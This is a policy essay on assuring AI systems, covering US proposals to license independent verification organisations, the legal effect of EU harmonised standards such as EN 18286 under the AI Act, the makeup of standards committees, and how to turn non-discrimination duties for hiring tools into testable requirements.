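Virginia considered a licensing scheme that would have given firms no advantage in court for taking part. The February 2026 version of the Virginia House of Delegates' *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have let a state agency license IVOs to verify AI systems, but no developer or deployer would have had to use them. Each applicant for a licence would have defined an acceptable level of risk and proposed ways to measure it. The agency would have had to revoke an IVO's licence if a system it had verified caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, though the agency could first have given the IVO a chance to fix the problem. The risk of losing their licences would have given IVOs a reason to be strict, but firms would have had little reason to hire them.

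Legislators reduced the bill to a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directed the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, which risks can be measured, and what the framework would cost. The report was due by 1 November 2026. The law passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, which Fathom (2026) presented as growing agreement that AI needs new kinds of oversight. Since the law only commissions a study, the votes are weak evidence of how many legislators would support licensing or liability protection.

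Other states have considered their own versions. In its letter to the California Assembly committee, TechNet cites a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and an IVO proposal in Ohio's HB 628, and warns that firms operating in several states could face incompatible best practices. The problem would be worse if each state attached legal protection to its own certificate, since a provider might need several certificates for one hiring tool.

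The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would make independent assessment compulsory for the largest AI developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce, which would report on the developer's handling of catastrophic risks at least every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill is still far from becoming law. According to Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

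The FRONTIER Act would give legal immunity to IVOs but not to the developers they assess. If a catastrophic risk materialised in a model that a licensed IVO had assessed, people could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. An IVO that had met its legal obligations and followed the department's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

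The bill probably grants this immunity because few assessors could afford to be sued over a disaster, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But an IVO that was merely careless could lose only its licence. For hiring tools, where the sums are much smaller, an assessor could buy insurance, so the case for immunity is weaker.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, including audits of catastrophic risk. It would leave in place generally applicable laws and state civil rights rules for deployers, so the applicant's claim against the employer would survive. SB 813's evidence clause would probably survive too, because it imposes no duties on developers.

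### Whether protection is worth offering

Supporters of liability protection argue that firms need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the reward as a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Freedman argued to Axios that certified firms would meet a higher standard than the rest of the industry, so the whole system would carry less risk. On this view, some injured people would find it harder to win in court, but fewer people would be injured.

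The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis predicted that giving certificate holders legal protection would reduce safety. A developer with a certificate would have little financial reason to do more than the certifier required. A deployer would have a reason not to look for problems, because if it knew of a danger, an accident could be treated as intentional misconduct. An employer with similar protection might stop comparing how many men and women its tool rejects. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

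The original bill had some safeguards against outdated tests. Certifiers would have to explain how long a certificate would last and which updates would require a new one, and the attorney general could revoke the designation of a certifier whose methods had become obsolete. But a developer would keep its protection until someone withdrew the certificate, and anyone injured before then would have no claim. A coalition including the advocacy group Tech Equity pointed out that the protection would continue even if the attorney general had already begun to act against the certifier.

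Firms may also seek a certificate to win the trust of customers and government buyers, which the Judiciary Committee suggested might be incentive enough. If it is not, a legislature can make assessment compulsory, as the coalition preferred and as the FRONTIER Act proposes for the largest developers. Liability protection is needed only if a scheme must be voluntary and firms have no other sufficient reason to join.

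Nobody has yet tested these predictions on AI. SB 813's history casts some doubt on the idea that legal protection attracts firms. TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill even when it offered near-total immunity, because they disliked how the scheme would work and who would run it. Individual firms might still have joined despite their associations' objections.

The firms most likely to be sued have the most to gain from legal protection, and some of them will have the worst tools. King and Lenox found that poor performers could hide among better firms in the chemical industry's programme, where membership brought only a better reputation. A certificate that also defeated lawsuits would be more attractive to such firms, so the test for obtaining it would have to be correspondingly strict.

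The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned legislators against deciding too early what rules should exist and who should certify compliance. A legislature can correct a mistake more easily if it starts by giving a code or certificate only a weak legal effect. Courts can give less weight to a certificate that turns out to be poor evidence, whereas a safe harbour would protect certificate holders until the legislature or regulator acted.

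For hiring tools, where employers already have a binding duty, the best starting point is to admit certificates as evidence and allow them to reduce fines. Certificates could have a stronger effect, such as a presumption that the employer complied, once a scheme has shown that its tests predict how tools perform in use. Even then, the presumption should cover only the version of the tool that the certifier tested and the kind of job it was tested for. It should lapse when the employer learns of a possible fault. The employer should also have to give the applicant its data on who passed the screening, because she could not realistically rebut the presumption without it.

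## How European standards give a presumption of conformity

The European Union gives its AI standards more legal weight than California gives its audits. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity with the law, which authorities can rebut. California considered a similar presumption for lawsuits, but the European one mainly affects dealings between a provider and its regulator.

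The Union has regulated many products this way since 1985. Legislators write essential requirements into the law, and standards bodies supply the technical detail. The AI Act of 2024 applies this method to high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or identifying people by their faces. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under a law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices.

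### From legal requirement to cited standard

The table follows the procedure for EN 18286, a standard on quality management and the first to complete every step for the AI Act.

| Step | Who acts | What happened with EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirement | Parliament and Council | Article 17 of the Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system |
| Request | Commission | Sent in 2023, before the Act passed, and amended in 2025 |
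| Drafting | Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Draft ready in October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies and anyone else who comments | Opened in late 2025 |
| Approval | National standards bodies | Vote closed on 11 June 2026, adoption on 12 July |
| Assessment | Commission | Compared the standard with the Act and the request |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Commission | 14 October 2026 |

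CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, gives the date of the vote. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives the dates of adoption and citation.

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. The European Commission monitors their work but does not draft the standards itself. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating the openness of the process, the Commission said that seven of its officials had registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

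The Commission has the most power at the end of the process. Its assessors check whether a standard agrees with the Act, leaves no room for arbitrary choices and contains tests that others can reproduce. The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard, but it cannot rewrite one. Following a standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

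### What the provider gains

Article 40 of the Act limits the presumption to the requirements that a cited standard covers. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to disprove conformity. Suppose the provider of the tool that rejected the warehouse applicant also sells it in Ireland and follows a cited standard on datasets. If the Irish regulator suspects that the training data misrepresent women, the regulator has to prove a breach of the Act, whereas the provider would have to prove compliance if it had not followed the standard.

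Standards are voluntary, and a provider may show compliance in another way. The presumption applies only under the AI Act, so a rejected applicant who sues an Irish employer under equality law does not have to overcome a presumption that the tool treated her fairly.

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. It may do this only if it has not cited a standard on the same requirement and does not expect to do so within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption as standards, but a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. When the Commission later cites a standard on the same requirement, it must repeal the overlapping specification.

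### When a provider needs a notified body

Article 43 lets the providers of most systems listed in Annex III assess their own compliance. The provider of a hiring tool or a credit model checks its own quality management and technical documentation, then declares that the system complies. The provider can do this whether or not it follows any standards.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, which include remote facial recognition, emotion recognition, and software that sorts people into categories by their physical features. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. If they have not, or if neither exists, a notified body, which is an assessor designated by a member state, has to examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the Commission cites a standard with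 a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part. When the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

For biometric systems, standards shift the burden of proof and also affect whether a provider needs outside assessment. A company selling facial recognition software could not assess itself using EN 18286 alone, because that standard covers only quality management. Once the Commission has cited standards for all the other requirements, the company could use them to avoid outside assessment. A weak biometric standard would therefore do more damage than a weak standard for hiring tools, whose providers can assess themselves with or without standards.

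### What EN 18286 covers and leaves out

EN 18286 is a standard for providers on quality management, one of the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards. CEN-CENELEC, whose members sell the standard, exaggerates in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) when it says that the standard "changes everything".

Each harmonised standard for the Act has an annex that matches the standard's clauses to legal provisions. In EN 18286, Annex ZA does this for the quality management duties in Article 17. Following the standard creates no presumption of conformity with a provision that is not in the annex. The table compares clauses in the October 2025 draft with related subjects for which the Commission requested separate standards.

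| Subject | Clause in the draft of EN 18286 | Left to another standard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Actions to address risks | The risk management system required by Article 9 |
| Data | Data management | Quality and governance of datasets (Article 10) |
| Records | Documents that the firm keeps | Logs that the AI system records automatically (Article 12) |
| Testing | Verification and validation | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
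| Use after sale | Post-market monitoring and reports of serious incidents | No separate request |

Human oversight and information for users also need their own standards. The maker of a hiring tool can therefore follow EN 18286 and still have no presumption that its training data are good enough or that its error rates are acceptable. The draft's annex on consulting people whose fundamental rights the system may affect is "informative", which means it is guidance rather than a requirement.

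The wording of Article 40 also leaves some doubt about whether the presumption covers Article 17. Its first paragraph applies the presumption to the requirements for high-risk AI systems in Section 2 of Chapter III, but Article 17 is in Section 3, which covers the obligations of providers and others. The European Commission mentioned only Articles 9 to 15 when it described the presumption in its standardisation request. However, a sentence that legislators added to Article 40 in 2026 refers to a presumption for both sections, and the Commission has now cited EN 18286. Regulators will probably accept the wider reading, but until a court confirms it, a cautious provider should keep evidence that it meets Article 17 directly.

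### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard, does not give a firm the same presumption. The Commission concluded that the standard could not serve for Article 17. It told the Ombudsman that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A biased hiring tool may pose little risk to its provider's objectives and still seriously harm applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 requires firms to assess how their systems affect people, but it leaves them more freedom to set their own goals than the Act does.

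An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still save a firm some work. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex comparing its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*, a sales page for the British edition, recommends that firms already using the international standard map it to the Act's obligations. A firm would then have to fill the gaps. The presumption depends on following EN 18286, with or without a certificate, so a certificate for that standard would only be evidence that the firm follows it.

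### Late standards and a skipped vote

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. EN 18286, the first standard published in support of the Act, came out five years later, before the data standard. CEN-CENELEC said future standards would also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. CEN's catalogue lists the risk management standard, EN 18228, as under development.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC wanted the delayed standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The Commission then has to assess each one, and it took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. At that pace, a standard adopted in December 2026 would not give a presumption of conformity until about March 2027.

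To meet their target, the boards changed the procedure in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as exceptional and temporary. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could give final comments on these drafts before a public enquiry. If the enquiry was positive, the boards would skip the formal vote and the committee would address any comments in the standard's next version.

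Outsiders can still object during the enquiry, but under this procedure their objections may come too late to change the first version. For example, an equality body might point out that a draft data standard lets providers test hiring tools only on people whom employers have already hired. The committee could publish the standard with that fault and start correcting it afterwards. Only the Commission's assessment could then stop the faulty version from giving a presumption of conformity. EN 18286 itself seems to have gone through a formal vote, since the catalogue records one.

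### How late standards delayed the law

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and a year later to products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. Its preamble gives the late standards as one reason, but also mentions late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, so finished standards alone might not have prevented the delay.

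The postponement will last much longer than sixteen months for some systems, because the Act mostly exempts those already on the market. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

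Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications as a fallback, but it did not do so in time. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage. It wanted to keep supporting JTC 21, valued the consensus behind standards, and thought it could fill gaps with guidance. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The Act's duties did not legally depend on the standards. Without them, a provider could have decided for itself how to test a hiring tool, and a regulator could have judged whether the tests were good enough. But legislators feared that applying the duties without standards would lead to high costs and different interpretations in different countries, so the pace of a private committee helped determine when the duties began. An industry that expects legislators to wait for its standards has less reason to finish them, though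 the regulation contains no claim that companies slowed the work on purpose.

The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final regulation sets fixed dates, which is safer because further delays at CEN and CENELEC will not automatically postpone the rules. Legislators could still postpone them again. A country that wants to rely on private standards could reduce the risk of postponement by requiring its regulator to start drafting a public specification if the private standard is not ready well before the duty applies.

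### AI inside products that other laws cover

Many high-risk systems also fall under a product law. The AI Act lists these laws in two sections of Annex I. Products under Section A, which includes medical devices, toys and lifts, must meet both their own law and the AI Act. Very little of the AI Act applies directly to products under Section B, which includes civil aviation, and similar requirements are added to the product's own law instead.

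A sepsis model sold as a medical device would usually come under Section A. Its maker follows the assessment procedure in the medical device law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they have applied harmonised standards. A manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. Adding AI to a product does not by itself force the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor.

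Manufacturers may have to do similar work under both laws, and the 2026 regulation offers two ways to reduce the overlap. One is a new Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit specific AI Act requirements where a Section A law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. The limit must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements are affected, and the Parliament or the Council can block its decisions.

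The Commission will have to compare the laws requirement by requirement. A device law might match the AI Act on managing risks to patients but require less on bias in training data. The Commission could then limit the duty on risk management and leave the duty on data in place.

The regulation also tells the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with both sets of rules at once. These standards could save manufacturers from testing and documenting the same product twice, but they would also give the standards bodies more work when the basic AI standards are already late.

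Machinery has moved from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs and incident reports. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can follow the ones cited under the AI Act and receive a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. A maker of factory robots will therefore deal mainly with one law, though the technical requirements may change little.

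None of these changes affects hiring tools or credit models that are not part of such a product.

### Voluntary codes under Article 95

Trade associations can also write codes of conduct under Article 95 of the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, must encourage these codes together with the member states. A code can commit firms to apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. A recruiters' association might do this for software that only schedules interviews. For any AI system, a code can also cover matters such as environmental impact and the protection of vulnerable people.

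Providers and deployers can write a code themselves or leave it to an organisation that represents them. Following such a code gives no presumption of conformity. Neither does following the Act's codes of practice, which cover general-purpose AI models and the labelling of AI-generated content, although the Commission assesses whether those codes are adequate.

Sector codes could be most useful to deployers, because the harmonised standards mainly help providers. An employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. EN 18286 does not explain how a recruitment department should do either. An association could describe how much time a recruiter needs to check the tool's rankings and when to overrule them, but the Act would give its members no presumption of conformity for following this advice. If the association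 wants its methods to provide that presumption, its experts have to apply through a national standards body to join JTC 21 and persuade the committee to adopt the methods.

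## Who should write the rules, and under what checks

It matters who drafts a sector code, because the drafters decide which faults a hospital or a bank must look for. Likewise, an employers' association that wants its hiring methods in a European standard has to persuade JTC 21, the AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, so it matters who else is on the committee. Whoever sets up a code has to choose who convenes the drafters, how to divide the seats, who pays for members without a commercial interest, what to publish, who can block the text and when to revise it.

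The European Union has used different procedures for JTC 21's standards and the AI Act's code of practice on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

| | Standards from JTC 21 | General-purpose AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Convenor | Two private standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The Commission's AI Office |
| Drafters | Experts nominated mainly by national standards bodies | Independent chairs and vice-chairs |
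| Approval | National standards bodies | The chairs settle the text, and public bodies assess it |
| Effect | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission cites the standard | No presumption of conformity |

### Who convenes the drafters

The convenor can influence what the drafters start from. In JTC 21, work often begins with an open call for contributions, and a company can offer its internal policy as the first text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, described this in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The investigation also found that a dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management rules delayed work by more than a year. Large American firms favoured using it. Some interviewees suspected that big companies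 wanted the delay, but the investigation contains no documents to prove it.

A public convenor can appoint drafters who do not sell the product. For the general-purpose code, the AI Office chose chairs such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. However, the model providers also met the chairs in workshops without the other participants. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology firms had "structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

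Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found in *Regulating AI Agents* that the code contains extensive requirements for providers on cybersecurity and preventing misuse, although the Act itself pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still had to comply with the Act and show its compliance in another way. No single company could stop the code by refusing to sign, but the providers had some bargaining power because a code that none of them signed would have been of little use.

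The Commission followed a similar procedure for its 2026 code on marking AI-generated content, such as deepfakes. Six independent experts developed the code with outside input, according to *European Commission Publishes Final AI Content Labelling Code of Practice*, a notice from CEPIS, a federation of computing societies. The Commission consulted on two drafts within six months before it published the final text on 10 June, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. By contrast, JTC 21 took five years to produce its first standard for the Act. But the Commission also gave firms less than seven weeks, until 27 July, to decide whether to be among the code's first signatories.

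For a sector code, the regulator should appoint a chair from outside the industry and let industry experts supply technical drafts. The code would then draw on the industry's knowledge without starting from one firm's policy.

### How to share the seats

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to identify who sits on JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list. It searched mainly on LinkedIn and found 143 people described, by themselves or by others, as taking part. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

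The Commission put the total at more than 200, so the list was incomplete, and the investigators could not confirm every name on it. Consultants may be overrepresented, because they can win clients by advertising such work on LinkedIn, while civil servants have less to gain. The investigators, however, saw no reason to expect a bias in who reported their membership.

The European Commission at first accepted that industry had a majority of the experts and told the investigators that this was "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 had launched in March 2025. The Commission did not give the response rate, and the results are on a platform that outsiders cannot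 access.

Both figures may be right. Without the consultants, the corporate share in Corporate Europe Observatory's count falls to 38%. If the questionnaire classed self-employed consultants as independents, that alone could explain much of the difference.

Neither figure measures influence well. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, and so can place staff in several delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. They had to present their national committee's agreed position, but those committees also lean towards industry. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. In the United States, critics of the Coalition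 for Health AI have also complained about the influence of large technology firms.

A limit on seats should therefore apply to each corporate group rather than to each person or country. Consultants should name the clients who pay them to attend. The Commission rejects its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups as a model because they would exclude AI providers, whose expertise the committee needs, but a duty to disclose interests would not exclude anyone.

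Competitors who meet to write a code may also agree on things that harm their customers. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed in technical meetings not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. Makers of hiring tools could agree that none of them would test for bias beyond the code's minimum. The Commission's competition guidelines normally accept standard-setting if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt the standard, and firms can obtain it on fair terms. Drafters should also avoid discussing prices or customers, and leave members free to do more than the code requires.

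### Who pays for consumers, workers and patients

EU law gives small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers a right to representation in standard-setting, and the Commission funds one organisation for each. The one for small firms, Small Business Standards, chairs the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management.

ANEC, which represents consumers, may send someone to any CEN-CENELEC committee or working group and give an opinion on whether to adopt a standard, but it has no vote. Its page *Ongoing and past projects*, which invites other groups to join the work, describes the national standards bodies as the final decision-makers and reports that industry sends the vast majority of the experts.

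ANEC therefore tries to get consumer advocates into the national committees. In 2025 it used a foundation grant to set up and train a task force of nine experts from eight countries for this work. It also planned a checklist on fundamental rights for civil society groups to use when commenting on drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning, but doesn't name a requirement that ANEC changed. It is easier to show that consumer advocates attended meetings than that they influenced the text. *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024), a joint paper by ANEC and the European consumers' federation BEUC, draws this distinction between access and effective participation.

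Effective participation takes money and time. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) an average of €366,000, but these sums have to cover standards of every kind. The Commission says EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback and attending meetings was a full-time job, and someone from another non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to documents.

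None of the four organisations specifically represents patients. A patients' group with concerns about a sepsis model would have to work through ANEC or a national body, or apply for observer status. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests funding more categories of organisation, giving more grants to individual civil society experts, and paying for a central hub to support them.

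A hospital code could fund patient representatives through a levy on member hospitals. The regulator should collect and distribute the money, so that the industry cannot cut off its critics as the American chemical industry did when it abolished its public panel.

### What to publish

If drafts and comments are secret, outsiders cannot tell who weakened a requirement or why. JTC 21 keeps its working documents within the participating bodies. Its code of conduct forbids members to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent, except for information in the official minutes. The committee's platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them, so even the Commission cannot look up an expert's employer there.

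Outsiders have their main chance to influence a draft during the public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment without joining a standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The newsletter also reports that the committee has set strict time limits for resolving comments. These may reduce delays but leave less time for difficult objections.

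*James Elliott Construction* (2016) is one of two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that affect how much secrecy the law allows. In that case, an Irish dispute over building materials, the Court held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law", even though a private body writes it, because products that meet the standard are presumed to conform to the legislation it supports. The ruling also requires the Commission to monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text.

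Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which the standards bodies sell. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must have free access to the law. The Commission accepts that this applies to any standard it has cited in the Official Journal. It cited EN 18286 in October 2026, so by its own interpretation it should now give a copy to anyone who asks, although national standards bodies still sell the text.

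The Commission does not accept that the ruling covers drafts, minutes or lists of members. It argues that these have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The Court has not decided the point, as the European Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

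Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, which is summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She was satisfied that the Commission had taken steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness. For now, the public has a right to read the finished rule, but whether people may also learn who argued for which clause is not settled.

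A sector code's drafters can go further by publishing each draft, every comment with the name of the organisation that sent it, and their own replies. A body that relies on income from selling its documents will resist this, so a regulator that wants an open procedure may have to help pay for it.

### Who can block the text, and when to review it

JTC 21 seeks consensus among its members, which prevents a narrow majority from imposing its preferred method but also lets determined objectors weaken the text. An expert who sits on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry lobbying often reduced international standards to recommendations, because requirements "cost industry a lot of money". Independent chairs can settle such disputes themselves, so their judgement and independence matter more.

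ANEC and ETUC cannot block a JTC 21 standard, and the Commission can only refuse to cite it. ANEC and BEUC propose a Standardisation Scrutiny Board within the Commission, with expertise beyond engineering, to assess whether drafts comply with EU law. For a sector code, the regulator should have the final veto, because if every group had one, any of them could hold up the code indefinitely. Patient, worker and consumer members should be able to demand a written answer when the committee rejects their objection, and the regulator should read that answer before approving the code.

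CEN and CENELEC normally review a standard within five years, which is too long for AI. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable, an assumption that fails for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. A code for software that ranks job applications may have no rules for an agent that contacts applicants and rejects them itself. A yearly review would suit AI better, with an earlier one after a serious incident or an important court ruling. A fixed review date is especially important when a committee puts off objections until the next version, as JTC 21 may do with its six most delayed drafts.

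### Whether engineers can settle questions of rights

Even a balanced and open committee may be the wrong body to decide some matters. ANEC and BEUC want EU law to state that harmonised standards must not define ethical values or interpret the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They take the idea from a German standard on the principles of standardisation. They argue that standards bodies lack both the democratic legitimacy and the expertise for such questions.

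Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with health and safety. Engineers can measure how easily a toy catches fire, but a committee cannot decide by measurement how much unequal treatment to tolerate. The AI Act requires providers to examine their data for possible biases and to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but it sets no numerical threshold for either.

A technical definition can also contain a value judgement. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition of risk would have let firms "balance off profit against human rights". Nobody had challenged it in the international committee until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. This supports the critics' claim that technical committees can overlook questions of rights, but it also shows that a committee can notice them when the law requires it to.

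Defenders of standards can reply that engineers need to specify only procedures. A standard for hiring tools could set out how to choose a test sample, how to compare results for men and women, and who receives the report. A public body would decide how large a gap is acceptable.

In its checklist for assessing standards, the Commission partly supports this division of labour by telling drafters to avoid interpreting legal requirements. The Commission also requires standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard on bias can meet both requirements only if someone outside the committee has set the threshold, because otherwise each provider chooses its own. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged that standards focused on process tend to make outcomes harder to enforce.

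The choice of procedure can also affect people's rights. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A screening tool passes 40 of the qualified men, 32 of the qualified women and nobody else. It misses one in five qualified applicants of each sex, so a test of missed candidates shows no difference. But the tool passes 40% of all men and 32% of all women, so a test of overall pass rates shows a gap. Engineers can calculate both figures, but they have no special authority to decide which one should matter in law.

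Public bodies should therefore choose the measure, the groups to compare and the threshold, after engineers have explained what each option would mean in practice. If a regulator has not made these choices, a code should require each firm to publish the measure and threshold it used, so that the regulator or a rejected applicant can challenge them.

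## Turning a general duty into testable requirements: the case of hiring tools

A regulator that has chosen a measure of fairness still needs someone to turn it into a test. Suppose an association of warehouse companies is writing a code for the screening tools its members use to hire supervisors. The members already have a duty not to discriminate by sex. The code has to explain that duty precisely enough that two assessors visiting the same company would reach the same conclusion.

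### From the duty to a test

Drafters can work through seven steps. The table gives a shortened entry for each.

| Step | Entry in the warehouse code |
|---|---|
| Name the duty and who holds it | The employer must not use a selection practice that puts women at an unjustified disadvantage |
| Map the use | The tool scores every application, and recruiters read only those above a cut-off |
| List the ways to breach the duty | For example, the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their careers |
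| Choose a control for each | The employer removes career gaps from the criteria, or shows why the job needs unbroken experience |
| Define the evidence | The criteria in each version of the tool, and counts of the women and men who applied and passed |
| Set a threshold, or explain why there is none | The employer investigates when the gap in pass rates reaches a stated size |
| Say what happens on failure | Recruiters read the rejected applications themselves until the employer has fixed or justified the practice |

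The career-gap example comes from *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), guidance from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The guidance warns that screening tools may treat such gaps in a way that disadvantages parents, carers and disabled people.

The employer holds the duty but the provider controls the model, so the code has to specify what employers should demand in their contracts, such as test results and notice of every update. Mapping how the tool is used then helps the assessor decide where to measure. If recruiters read only applications that score above 70, the share of each sex that scores above 70 matters, and the average score for each sex may reveal little.

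Different breaches need different controls. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that a tool can discriminate because of how an employer defines a good employee. An employer that uses punctuality as the measure may disadvantage people with an immigrant background if they are poorer on average and live further from work. A tool can also learn from biased decisions. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program from its old admissions files that reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. A code could require employers to justify their definition of a good employee in writing, but someone would have to examine the training data to find bias in past decisions.

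An assessor can check a promise to "test the tool for fairness" only if it is turned into a specific requirement, for example to keep a dated file showing how many women and men applied and how many passed, for each type of job and each version of the tool.

Some requirements should not specify a number. A code might require that recruiters be able to overrule the tool, but the right number of overrulings depends on how often the tool is wrong. The drafters should explain this and require a record of each overruling.

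### Process, performance and outcome requirements

A process requirement is an action the employer must take, such as naming a manager who can suspend the tool. An assessor can check it from records and interviews before any applicant uses the tool. But, as with ISO/IEC 42001, meeting it does not guarantee fair results.

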